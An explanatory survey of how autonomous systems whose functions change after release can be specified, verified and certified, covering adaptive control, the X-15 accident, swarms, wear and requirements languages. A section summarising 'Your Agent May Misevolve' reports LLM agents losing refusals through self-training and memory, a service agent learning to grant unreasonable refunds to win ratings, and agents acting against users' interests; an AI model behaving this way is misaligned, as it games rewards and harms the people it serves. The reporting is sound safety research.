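# Autonomous systems whose functions change: specification, design, verification, validation and regulation

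## What evolving functionality is and what the standard lifecycle assumes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a robot that fetches shelves in a warehouse. Most machines do the same job throughout their service life, but the functions of some autonomous systems change. These systems may learn while they work, receive new software, change shape, or belong to a group whose joint behaviour shifts as members join and leave. Engineers call this ability to adapt and change function over time evolving functionality. It fits badly with the usual methods of specifying, testing and certifying a product, because they describe the product as it was when testing ended.

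Suppose a manufacturer tests a warehouse robot on an agreed set of routes, and a safety assessor uses the results to approve it for work among people. Over the next few months the robot learns from its own trips that a passage behind the packing tables is quicker, and starts using it. The requirements never mentioned the passage, no test run used it, and packers sometimes kneel there to pick things up. It is now unclear what the approval covers. It may cover only the robot as it was on the day of the tests, in which case it has lapsed. It may cover any robot of this type that stays below a certain speed and keeps a certain distance from people, whatever its route. Or it may cover the learning procedure and every route that procedure could ever produce. An assessor would need different evidence for each reading, but doesn't have to choose between them for an ordinary machine.

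*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that works out for itself how to achieve what people tell it to achieve. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help, but the paper classes it as automated rather than autonomous because its owners control its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. A specification is a definitive description of what a system must and must not do, which engineers use both to build the system and to check it. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means gathering evidence that the system serves its purpose in its real environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the usual summary, in which verification asks whether the engineers built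 the system correctly and validation asks whether they built the right system.

Software can pass verification and still fail validation. Shaw's *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) retells an old case from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor under the rule that after a fault it should leave all controlled variables as they were. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The process engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean the software's own settings, including the valve's, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Such software would pass verification against the programmers' reading of the rule but fail any validation that included the reactor's behavior.

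Certification is a formal decision, usually by a regulator or an accredited body, that the evidence about a system satisfies the applicable rules. The evidence is often presented in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, takes this approach. According to the National Academies, it requires every safety claim to have evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

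### The V-model and what it takes for granted

Engineers usually picture the development lifecycle as a letter V. They work down the left arm from system requirements to a system specification and then to designs for smaller and smaller parts. At the bottom they write the code, build the hardware or train the model. They then work up the right arm, testing the parts, joining them, testing the joined system and validating the whole against the need that started the work. Approval and deployment follow. The two arms correspond level by level. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* explains that the V in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, pairs each kind of test with the design or requirements document it checks against. This pairing helps engineers trace a failed test to a particular document, but it also makes change hard to handle, because a test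 result means little once the document or the product has changed.

At the top of the left arm, engineers assume that the requirements are complete. Before the system goes into service, they analyse hazards, assess risks, decide on safeguards and write down what the system must do. For the warehouse robot, this might include a list of aisles and the people likely to be in each. That list goes out of date when the robot finds its own routes. Machine learning weakens the assumption even before anything changes, because engineers effectively specify what a learned component does through its training data, and the National Academies point out that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. They also describe "open worlds", where a system will meet things that did not exist when its builders gathered the data, such as a new kind of vehicle, even within its operating domain (the conditions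 in which it is meant to work).

Engineers rely on a fixed design when they split the requirements among components. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Testing that directly would require putting a great many unverified vehicles on the road, so engineers instead derive reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together meet the target. The derivation applies only to the components as designed. If the vision component then learns to recognise pedestrians sooner but cyclists later, its overall score may not change, but the braking controller that depended on its old pattern of errors will have the wrong margin.

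The tests on the right arm assume that the version under test is the version in use. This assumption can fail even when no learning is involved. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. Shaw cites damage estimates of over $5 billion. The company's initial analysis, in her paraphrase, was that it had validated the last code release in February and had only released data since. The parameters of a learned model are also data, so a company that reruns its tests only when the code changes would not retest a robot that had been completely retrained.

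Finally, the standard lifecycle treats approval as a single event. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that certification based on a pre-deployment snapshot is poorly suited to systems whose models, data and surroundings keep changing. A *White paper* (2026) on bringing civilian research into defence makes the same criticism of acquisition and supply-chain checks that all lead up to one delivery milestone.

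Some difficulties with machine learning in the V-model don't come from change, though. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist whom Shaw cites, argues that machine learning breaks the V because its results are probabilistic and the V depends on rigorous checks at each interface. If Koopman is right, this problem applies even to a model that never changes after training. The National Academies are less pessimistic and rework the V phase by phase for learned components. Their dispute is about how much confidence a test can give when it is run, while evolving functionality raises the separate question of how long that confidence lasts.

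### Reacting, being updated and changing itself

People often call a system "adaptive" when it does something new, but new behaviour can come about in quite different ways. Call the rule that turns a system's inputs into its actions its policy, and write it

a = π(x; θ)

where a is the action, x is everything the system currently senses or has stored, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training produced.

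A system that only reacts has a constant θ and a varying x. When a warehouse robot drives round a pallet blocking the aisle, it may take a path nobody has seen before, but its policy is still the one the assessor examined. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares a thermostat, which switches between two modes at set temperatures, with a chess robot, which has no ready-made controller and works out a strategy from the position on the board. The chess robot is far less predictable, but it can work out its strategy without altering itself. The paper lists self-adaptation as a separate aspect of autonomy, in which learning and reasoning change how the system manages its goals and makes its plans.

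When updates come by release, θ changes on a known date and stays fixed until the next release. Engineers call a learned component updated this way a locked model. The National Academies describe an update loop of this kind for open worlds, in which the system detects a novel kind of vehicle and engineers collect training and verification data for it, retrain the perception system and adapt the path planning to it. The product changes repeatedly, but people make each change and can test it before anyone relies on it.

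A system that changes itself in service has an update rule U that runs while it works:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, xₜ)

Online learning is the standard case. Its changes have no release date, and unless the designers build in a pause, the system uses each change before a person can test it.

All four assumptions of the V can hold for a system that only reacts, but x has too many possible values for tests to cover. Self-change breaks the assumptions continuously. Releases break them at known times, so engineers can in principle repeat the V for each release, although this takes extra work.

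Mathematically, the distinction between a robot that changes itself and one that merely reacts is artificial. If θ is treated as part of the system's memory, the self-changing robot is a fixed program with a larger x. Engineers could therefore try to verify π and U together, once, before release. But they would have to show that the robot behaves acceptably for every θ that U can reach, whereas the usual test campaign examines only one.

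The warehouse robot is also a borderline case. Its shortcut behind the packing tables is a reaction if it stores travel times on a map and a fixed planner picks the quickest path. But if it has adjusted the network that determines how close it may come to a person, it has changed itself, and a packer watching it go by could not tell the difference. Neither description fits a swarm, a large group of simple robots whose joint behaviour can shift with their number while each member's program stays the same. One-time approval can also be inadequate for a system that only reacts. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) argued in a position paper that nobody can verify "once and for all" a group of machines that develop and exchange plans on the fly, and that they need re-validation and re-certification while they run.

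### Where the question took shape

Much of the vocabulary comes from one British project. In November 2020 a team at the University of Bristol began three and a half years of work on how to design and develop systems with evolving functionality, with £3 million from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, as the university announced in *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots*. The team became the Functionality Node of the national Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, one of six such nodes. It chose three technologies that adapt in fundamentally different ways: soft robots with flexible, compliant bodies, swarms, and uncrewed aircraft. Shane Windsor, the flight-dynamics researcher who led it, contrasted them with conventional systems, whose behaviour after they leave the factory engineers already know. The ethicist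 Jonathan Ives asked how anyone could come to trust a system that is "unpredictable by design". (Ives and two colleagues later objected to the word "autonomous" itself, as the TAS Functionality Node reported.)

According to the University of Bristol's *Regulatory requirements for evolving functionality in autonomous systems*, the project started from the view that existing regulations rest on "quasi-static design principles", which assume that a technology learns slowly enough for people to fully understand what it can do and intervene if needed. On this view, the problem is speed, because assessors have time to catch up with a robot that changes once a year but not with one that changes every night.

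The best-known statement of the problem is *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a roadmap by Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues that grew out of a September 2021 workshop and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2024. They say that existing standards and regulations do not accommodate adaptive systems, and that this keeps promising applications such as swarms and aircraft with learned flight control out of use. They name six aviation documents, including DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and say that none covers the kind of learning systems now being developed for uncrewed aircraft. They also say that the industry standards all explicitly or implicitly build on the sequence from requirements to testing before deployment. They want assurance to continue past design time, with "continuous certification at runtime".

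This is expert judgement from a workshop. Abeywickrama and colleagues did not take an adaptive aircraft through DO-178C and record where it failed, and they do not show that standards, rather than cost or immature technology, are holding swarms back. The observation about the order of the steps is harder to dispute because anyone can check it against the documents.

### Is this just maintenance?

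Software engineers can reply that software has always changed after release, and that they already manage this with version control, regression tests and maintenance contracts. In the National Academies' account, the standard safety lifecycle also requires engineers to monitor the system in service, update it as needed so that it continues to meet its safety requirements, and document every change. Nor were ordinary requirements ever as complete as the V-model assumes. Shaw, writing about software in general, describes real specifications as heterogeneous, evolving and incomplete. The roadmap acknowledges that its challenges are not specific to autonomous systems, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, says much the same of its own. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, treats checking these spacecraft as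 an extension of existing methods on a much larger scale, with more simulation output than engineers can review by hand.

The reply is largely right about updates by release. A new version of a locked model resembles a new version of anything else, and the hard part is knowing how much of the old evidence still applies. But maintenance as engineers practise it depends on people to decide on a change and to notice when it goes wrong. A system that changes itself does so without that human decision, and its autonomy makes people much less likely to notice problems. This is why Farrell and colleagues think that familiar problems matter more when systems decide with little or no human oversight. Shaw similarly argues that engineers should demand more confidence in any software when its failure would do more harm or when a human observer is less likely to catch the failure in time.

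Rough scores from the workshop behind Farrell and colleagues' report also suggest that autonomous systems are unusual less for how much they change than for what happens if a change goes wrong. A subgroup rated a set of autonomous systems, including a firefighting drone and a factory robot, from 0 to 5 on several characteristics. Every system scored 2 or 3 for expected change and 4 or 5 for risk. The participants call the ratings subjective, and the ratings should not be relied on heavily.

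The spacecraft roadmap *Planetary Exploration 3.0* shifts the emphasis of verification from confirming specific outputs under specific conditions to establishing that a system can adapt. A regression test cannot establish this, because it only compares the system's current output with its earlier output. Leahy and colleagues go further and want the system itself to determine whether a change has weakened its original verification, warn its users if so, and perhaps one day rerun the simulations and tests on its own. Someone would then have to verify the component that re-verifies the system, and they admit that they do not yet know how.

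## How a system's functions change after release

After release, a system's functions can change because a controller retunes itself, a group of machines grows or shrinks, a machine's body wears or changes shape, or software learns from experience or receives an update. These changes take anywhere from a fraction of a second to years. The self-tuning controller is the easiest to understand because its simplest form changes only one number.

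### Parameters that adapt in service

Engineers use adaptive controllers when they cannot know in advance how a machine will respond to its controls. Imagine a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright, and let x be its tilt. In a simplified model,

x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the rate at which the tilt changes, u is the motors' correction and a is a positive number that nobody has measured. Without a correction, the robot tips faster the further it leans. If the motors push back in proportion to the tilt, then u = −kx, where k is the gain, and the equation becomes x′ = (a − k)x. The robot recovers if k is larger than a. Since the engineers don't know a, they start k at zero and have the controller raise it by the rule

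k′ = g·x²

where g is a positive constant. While the robot leans, k rises. Once k passes a, the tilt shrinks and k rises more and more slowly.

Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, prove for a slightly more general system that the gain settles. In the robot's case, x² changes at the rate 2x·x′, which is 2(a − k)x². Because x² equals k′/g, this is the same as (2/g)(a − k)k′. Integrating from a starting tilt x₀ gives

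x² = x₀² + (2ak − k²)/g

The left side cannot be negative, so k has to stop where the right side reaches zero:

k = a + √(a² + g·x₀²)

When a and g both equal 1, a robot that starts with a tilt of 1 ends with a gain of about 2.4, and one that starts with a tilt of 3 ends with a gain of about 4.2. Two robots that are identical when they leave the factory can therefore have different controllers a minute later if one is bumped harder than the other.

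The weakness is that k can rise but never fall, because a square is never negative. This doesn't matter in the proof, where the tilt goes to zero. But a real controller uses a sensor reading, x + n, where n is noise, and the reading never settles at zero. If the noise is fast, k at first rises at about g times the average of n², even while the robot stands almost still. The rise slows as the gain grows, but k has no upper limit.

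Berger and colleagues give an exact example of the same failure, caused by an outside push instead of sensor noise. They set a to 0 and g to 1 and apply a push that approaches a constant strength of 3. The solution is x = (1 + t)^(−1/3) and k = 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1). The deviation still goes to zero, so a test that measured only the deviation would show steady improvement, even as the gain reaches 27 after about a thousand units of time and 297 after about a million.

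A very high gain is dangerous because real machines take time to respond. If a correction takes effect after a delay of τ, a simple loop of this kind oscillates more and more widely when kτ exceeds π/2. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit is a gain of about 15.7. If t is in seconds, the gain in the example reaches that limit in about four minutes. The machine's behaviour would give little warning of this, but a record of k would show the gain approaching the limit.

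Control engineers know several remedies, each of which reduces accuracy somewhat. Berger and colleagues stop the adaptation whenever the reading is inside a chosen band, and so accept any error within it. Another remedy is to add a leak, changing the rule to k′ = g·x² − σk, so that the gain decays when x is small. In the robot's equations, the leak leaves a permanent tilt of √(σa/g). *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) includes a simulation in which the parameters of a more elaborate controller grow without bound under a persistent disturbance unless the designer adds a leak term.

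### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew as high as 108 km. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect at that height, but their effect increased very quickly as the aircraft fell back into the atmosphere. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96 to deal with this change. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the control loop just began to oscillate, then used the size of that oscillation to hold the gain near the edge of instability. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the designers kept the gain this high because they wanted high performance everywhere the aircraft could fly.

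Unlike k in the worked example, this gain could fall. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's commands often pushed it below the intended value. But large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the fast oscillation that the gain changer measured. Because it detected no oscillation, the gain changer raised the gain past the limit. NASA reports that saturation briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

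The system worked well for most of its 65 flights, and NASA judged the X-15-3 better than the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. The system also hid changes that a pilot would normally feel. Engineers once coated one of the horizontal tail surfaces with about half an inch of experimental material, and the handling stayed the same. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gain compensated. They liked the automatic trimming, but NASA reported that they were "somewhat uncomfortable" about losing familiar cues.

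Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967 when the X-15-3 broke up in flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight second by second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe in the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The probe had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes (NASA, 2015). Adams reported warning lights, and then that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. Ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. After three revolutions the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system began to swing the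 control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Because pitch and roll used the same surfaces, saturation in one removed control of the other. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

This chain of events began with the electrical disturbance, not the adaptive system. Barshi and colleagues blame the disturbance on management, which had not required tests of experimental equipment under flight conditions, and they think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it. They list the design of the adaptive gain as a contributing factor. But they conclude that the oscillation it produced created the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that this would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. Engineers already knew the system tended to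 oscillate near maximum gain. According to NASA's 2015 account, they had considered this benign within the flight control system, and it became fatal only in combination with other failures.

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that one control surface suddenly lost 80% of its effect. Their model reproduced the drift, the spin and an oscillation in the gain. The simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, as the real one did, so the model is weaker evidence about the final seconds after that recovery. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Very few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so this is little evidence of how safe adaptive control is. NASA returned to adaptive control with new flight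 tests in 2013.

### Emergence in groups

A swarm's behaviour can change with its size because the number of robots determines how often each robot applies its rules about neighbours, such as stopping when another robot comes close. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that the swarm's function also depends on what each robot can do.

A developer can't test a swarm at two sizes and extrapolate to a third, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a robot alone in a room delivers 10 boxes an hour, and loses 2% of its time to stopping and steering around each additional robot. N robots then deliver 10N(1 − 0.02(N − 1)) boxes an hour. Ten robots deliver 82 boxes and 25 deliver 130, so a manager might reasonably buy more. But 40 robots deliver only 88. If ten of those 40 broke down and somebody carried them out, output would rise to 126. Real robots interfere with one another in messier ways, and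 a real swarm might jam abruptly instead of slowing down.

The change takes effect as soon as robots join, leave, fail or go to charge. Each robot's log shows it correctly avoiding obstacles, so only someone who measures the whole group will detect the drop in output. The operator who adds the robots may not realise that doing so changes the system's function.

A small change to the rule each robot follows can affect a swarm as much as a change in the number of robots. The TAS Functionality Node lists a simulation study in which robots with simple sensors wandered at random to find and fetch boxes from storage. The group performed drastically better when each robot could bias its movement with a compass reading, although the robots still used only local information. An update that looks trivial in one robot's code can therefore change the swarm a great deal, for better or worse. According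 to its pages, the node has also worked with Toshiba on how the complexity and number of robots affect a swarm's performance.

Faulty robots are harder for a swarm to handle than missing ones, because the other robots keep reacting to them. The node's researchers have looked for onboard measurements that let a robot detect its own faults. They found some that distinguished faulty robots from normal ones well in simulation, then tried to obtain the same measurements from real robots, since a real swarm may behave differently from a simulated one.

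If the members of a group also learn, they can settle into conventions that nobody wrote down. Another of the node's studies models this with autonomous cars turning left at a T-junction, where several combinations of actions are compatible and have different rewards. A car that has learned one convention could be unsafe among cars that have learned another, even if each car passed its tests alongside cars that shared its convention.

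### Wear, ageing and changes of shape

Physical changes can alter what a system's commands do even when its software stays the same. Suppose the balancing robot has a fixed gain k and motors of strength b, so that its tilt x follows x′ = ax + bu. With the command u = −kx, this becomes x′ = (a − bk)x. Let a be 1, k be 2, and b be 1 when the motors are new. At three-quarters strength, the robot recovers from a push half as fast as it did with new motors, and at half strength it doesn't recover at all. It stays upright as long as the motors are above half strength, so measuring how long it takes to recover would reveal the wear earlier than checking whether it falls over.

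That check would not work with an adaptive controller. As the motors weakened, the controller would raise k, and recovery would look normal until the motors reached their limit. The coated tail surface of the X-15-3 was a harmless case of this. To find wear in an adaptive machine, an engineer may have to look at how much the controller is compensating rather than how well the machine performs.

Some machines are designed to change shape in seconds. The TAS Functionality Node's aircraft researchers built a wing that sweeps back and forth like a bird's and tested it in a wind tunnel. Changing the sweep strongly altered the pitching moment, the turning force that tips the nose up or down. The researchers see this as a useful extra way to steer at low speed. It also means the same elevator command has different results at different sweep angles, so one set of handling tests cannot describe the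 aircraft at every angle.

TAS Functionality Node researchers also compared three ways of training a flight controller in simulation, then tested the results on a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. The controller trained on simple linear equations did badly in the tunnel, while those trained on a detailed simulation model or on many randomly varied models did well. The researchers then altered the aircraft by adding inertia, extending the elevator and offsetting an aileron. The controller trained on the detailed model performed poorly because that model described the aircraft before the changes, while the one trained on varied models kept its performance. The experiment tested only pitch control on one deliberately altered aircraft, so it does not show that varied training would handle every kind of wear.

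Soft robots, which have bodies of silicone or rubber, raise a further problem because the material performs some of the control. The node's researchers made a suction cup that grips without electronic control when the contact force passes a threshold. If the rubber stiffened with age, the cup would presumably start to grip at a different force, and reading the software would not reveal the change. In another experiment, they ground up old soft actuators and moulded the granules into new ones. Material with more recycled content failed at lower stress and strain, but its elasticity was very close to that of new silicone. A robot rebuilt this way would feel the same in ordinary handling but tear sooner under a heavy load.

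The user's body may also change. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a mobility device for a disabled child, who needs a different amount of help as their skills develop over the years. An elderly user or someone recovering from surgery may change gradually, suddenly or in a recurring pattern. A device that still gives the same help as on the first day will then give the wrong help, even though its software and hardware haven't changed.

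### Learning, forgetting and feedback

When a learned system trains on new data, it can lose skills it already had. Suppose a warehouse robot's speed on a loading ramp depends on the sum of two parameters, θ₁ + θ₂, and its speed in a new aisle depends only on θ₁. Both parameters start at 1, which gives the correct ramp speed of 2 km/h. The robot then practises in the new aisle, where the correct speed is also 2 km/h. Training raises θ₁ to 2 and leaves θ₂ at 1, since θ₂ has no effect in the aisle. The robot will now take the ramp at 3 km/h, an error that stays hidden until it returns there. Setting θ₂ to 0 would have made both speeds correct, but the new data contained no information about the ramp. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It happens even in networks with ample capacity for both skills.

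The actions of a robot that learns in service determine which data it will learn from next. Suppose a robot has driven down aisle A ten times at an average of 60 seconds, and aisle B takes 70. On the eleventh trip a spilled pallet blocks aisle A and the trip takes 300 seconds. The average for A is now about 82 seconds, so the robot switches to B. Someone clears the pallet an hour later, but the robot never drives down A again and so never corrects the average.

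Released updates can have both problems. If the developer trains the next version on logs from robots that all avoid aisle A, that version will also have no recent evidence about aisle A. But the developer can test the ramp before release and can usually restore the old version if a fault gets through. The drawback is that one release can put the same fault into every robot in the fleet on the same day.

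### Experiments on self-evolving agents

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on software that changes itself. Shao and colleagues studied agents that run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can write prose and code. Such an agent has a model, a memory of past tasks, a set of tools (small programs it can call) and a workflow that sets the order of its steps. The researchers examined how each of the four can change through ordinary work, and call the change "misevolution" when it has unintended harmful results.

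Models that write their own practice problems and train on them can become less safe. In one study, safety scores fell in every such model tested. The scores of two models, trained for 200 steps and tested every ten, fell gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites after training, though it had done both before. This looks like forgetting, since the practice tasks did nothing to reinforce refusal. Safety declined even when the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful, so filtering the data would not have prevented it. A further round of safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its score before self-training.

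Memory changed one agent's behaviour without any change to the model. The agent, which used the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote notes on the strategies that had succeeded. With those notes, it refused 54.4% of the harmful requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. About a quarter of the requests therefore ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. A developer who assumed that the product was unchanged because the model's parameters were locked would have missed this shift.

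In a simulated customer-service job, the change was sudden. The agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between those two checks and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. An inspector at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, though ten queries per check is a small sample.

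The researchers also wrote 40 artificial histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance and tested them on seven models. In one case, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The agents acted against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Telling the agents to treat the histories as references and not as rules reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows that the models will follow a misleading history, but it is weaker evidence of how often normal work produces one.

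Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second was similar but had a security risk, such as an archive with file paths that led outside the intended folder. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, ranging from 56% to 76% across models. In some of these cases the saved tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. An agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might make many of the same mistakes, so the figure does not isolate the effect of reusing tools. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of the copies. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that model's refusals to 69.0%.

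The workflow experiment is perhaps the most difficult case for an assessor, because the changed system looked harmless. Over 20 rounds, an automatic method improved the steps an agent followed to solve ordinary coding problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The improved workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which makes sense for ordinary code, but when the request was to write malware, the more detailed answer was also more dangerous.

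These results come from benchmark tests of models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist some of the changes better. The agents' gradual decline under self-training and their sudden collapse after one refund both count as learning from experience, but they need different kinds of checking. The table below separates learning in service from released updates.

| Mechanism | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Does the developer decide on each change? |
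|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters that adapt in service | Fractions of a second to minutes | Clear to someone who records the parameters; good performance can hide it from users | A reset restores the old values, if someone acts in time | No |
| Emergence in groups | As soon as robots join, leave or fail | Only in measurements of the whole group | Restoring the old number often works, but a jam may need clearing by hand | No; the operator often sets the number of robots |
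| Wear and ageing | Usually months or years | Inspection or slower recovery; adaptation can hide it | Only by repair or replacement | No |
| Deliberate change of shape | Seconds | Easy to see, though its effect on control may not be | Usually yes | No; the developer sets the permitted range |
| Learning in service, including memory, tools and workflow | Gradual, or sudden after one event | People can read notes and code, but need repeated tests to find changes in behaviour | Yes, if someone has kept an earlier copy | No |
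| Released updates | All at once, on a known date | The version number shows that something changed, and tests show some of what | Usually, by restoring the previous version | Yes |

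## Writing requirements for functions that will change

The warehouse robot's list of permitted aisles went out of date when the robot found a new one. An engineer could instead require the robot to reach its shelf within three minutes and to stay below 0.3 m/s whenever a person is within 2 m. Both requirements still apply in the new aisle because they concern the results of the robot's driving, not its route. Researchers at the University of Bristol worked on the general problem of defining what a system has to do while letting some of its properties change.

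Engineers can write such requirements precisely in temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give a common form:

◊[0,T] Target ∧ □[0,T] Safe

The diamond means "at some moment", the square means "at every moment" and T is the deadline. For the robot, T is three minutes, Target means being at the shelf and Safe means obeying the speed rule. The safety half should apply indefinitely, or the robot could speed past people after it arrives. Any route that satisfies both halves is acceptable, including routes nobody has thought of.

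The speed rule must always hold. The trip time may vary as long as it stays under three minutes, and the robot chooses the route. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes a similar arrangement in self-adaptive software, where engineers state objectives and constraints and the system works out at run time how to meet them.

Where performance may vary, engineers can set both a limit and a goal. Sogokon and colleagues quote sample requirements for a spacecraft that must point to within 1 degree "as a threshold" and 0.08 degrees "as an objective". An adaptive controller that slips from 0.08 to 0.5 degrees is worse but still acceptable. They also describe a proposal to rank requirements, with safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort. Adding up a score instead can let speed outweigh safety. If a robot earns one point for each second it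 saves and loses five for passing too close to a packer, it will pass too close whenever that saves six seconds or more. Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues warn in *Requirements-Aware Systems* that a weighted sum hides such conflicts.

Requirements on outcomes also have drawbacks. An inspector can check a list of aisles by reading it, but has to check the speed rule on every route the robot might learn. The outcome may also be vague. German traffic law requires a driver who changes lanes to overtake not to endanger anyone following, and researchers had to decide what "endanger" meant before they could put this rule into formal logic. Even a precise outcome can be the wrong one. The company Mobileye turned "reasonable care" into exact rules for driverless cars, and critics replied that the rules ensure only that the car does not cause an accident, not that it avoids accidents altogether.

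### Requirements that a system may partly meet

If every requirement is absolute, a system that cannot meet them all has no basis for giving up a trivial one to protect an important one. *RELAX*, a paper submitted in 2009, introduced a requirements language of the same name to deal with this. The engineer takes each sentence that contains "shall" and asks whether it must hold in all circumstances. If so, it becomes an invariant and is left unchanged. If not, the engineer writes down what in the environment could prevent the system from meeting it, which sensors can detect that, how their readings relate to it and which other requirements would suffer or benefit. The engineer then loosens the sentence with a phrase such as "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to".

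The paper's main example is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. One requirement was that her fridge shall detect food packages. Electronic tags can't account for everything in a fridge, especially half-eaten food, so the relaxed version requires the fridge to detect as many packages as possible. The engineer notes that this makes Mary's diet plan less reliable but helps the house save energy and respond quickly in an emergency. The requirement to use little energy is also relaxed, but the one to minimise delay after an alarm is an invariant. The house may therefore use more power in an emergency, but not save electricity by adding to that delay.

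RELAX gives these phrases a meaning through fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In the paper's illustration, a number counts as "roughly 2" to the degree

m(x) = 1 − |x − 2|/0.5

between 1.5 and 2.5, and to degree 0 elsewhere. The number 2.25 therefore scores 0.5. This isn't a probability, since nobody is in doubt about what the number is. For "as early as possible", the degree is 1 if the system acts at once and falls towards zero as time passes, but never reaches it.

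This makes compliance hard to check. An alarm that sounds a week late still satisfies "as early as possible" to a tiny degree, so no observation could show a violation. A relaxed requirement therefore needs a hard limit as well. Mary's drinking requirement includes one, because the system should keep her liquid intake as close as possible to the ideal during the day and must ensure a minimum before bedtime. The paper's example of an office that synchronises its owner's devices has no such limit. As many devices as possible should hold the same data, and "eventually" all of them must, but a phone could be out of date for a year without breaking that rule.

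*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that one can claim only that a system satisfies a relaxed requirement to some degree, and that stakeholders may not be happy with the designers' choice. In RELAX, stakeholders decide which requirements are invariants, but once they agree to relax a requirement, the developers decide how to use that freedom. The objection is therefore fair unless stakeholders also set the minimum degree of satisfaction.

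There was little practical evidence for the language when the paper appeared. The paper used an existing description of the smart home and simulated the decisions its users would have made. No industrial partner had applied RELAX independently, and no tool could yet detect relaxed requirements that contradicted each other. Ahmad, Belloir and Bruel, in *Modeling and verification of Functional and Non-Functional Requirements of ambient Self-Adaptive Systems*, later combined RELAX with methods for modelling and verification. *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (2019) applies RELAX beyond smart homes, using it to express requirements for aircraft landing gear.

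### Requirements that the running system can inspect

Requirements usually stay in a document that the finished system cannot read. Sawyer and colleagues propose keeping them in the system's memory, together with their purposes, the assumptions behind them and the components responsible for each. Suppose a program replaces a slow web service with a faster one that does the same job. The new service may cost more or be less secure, and the program can take this into account only if it can check the requirements on cost and security. Maintainers could also query the requirements, which Sawyer and colleagues think may be even more useful than letting the software query them.

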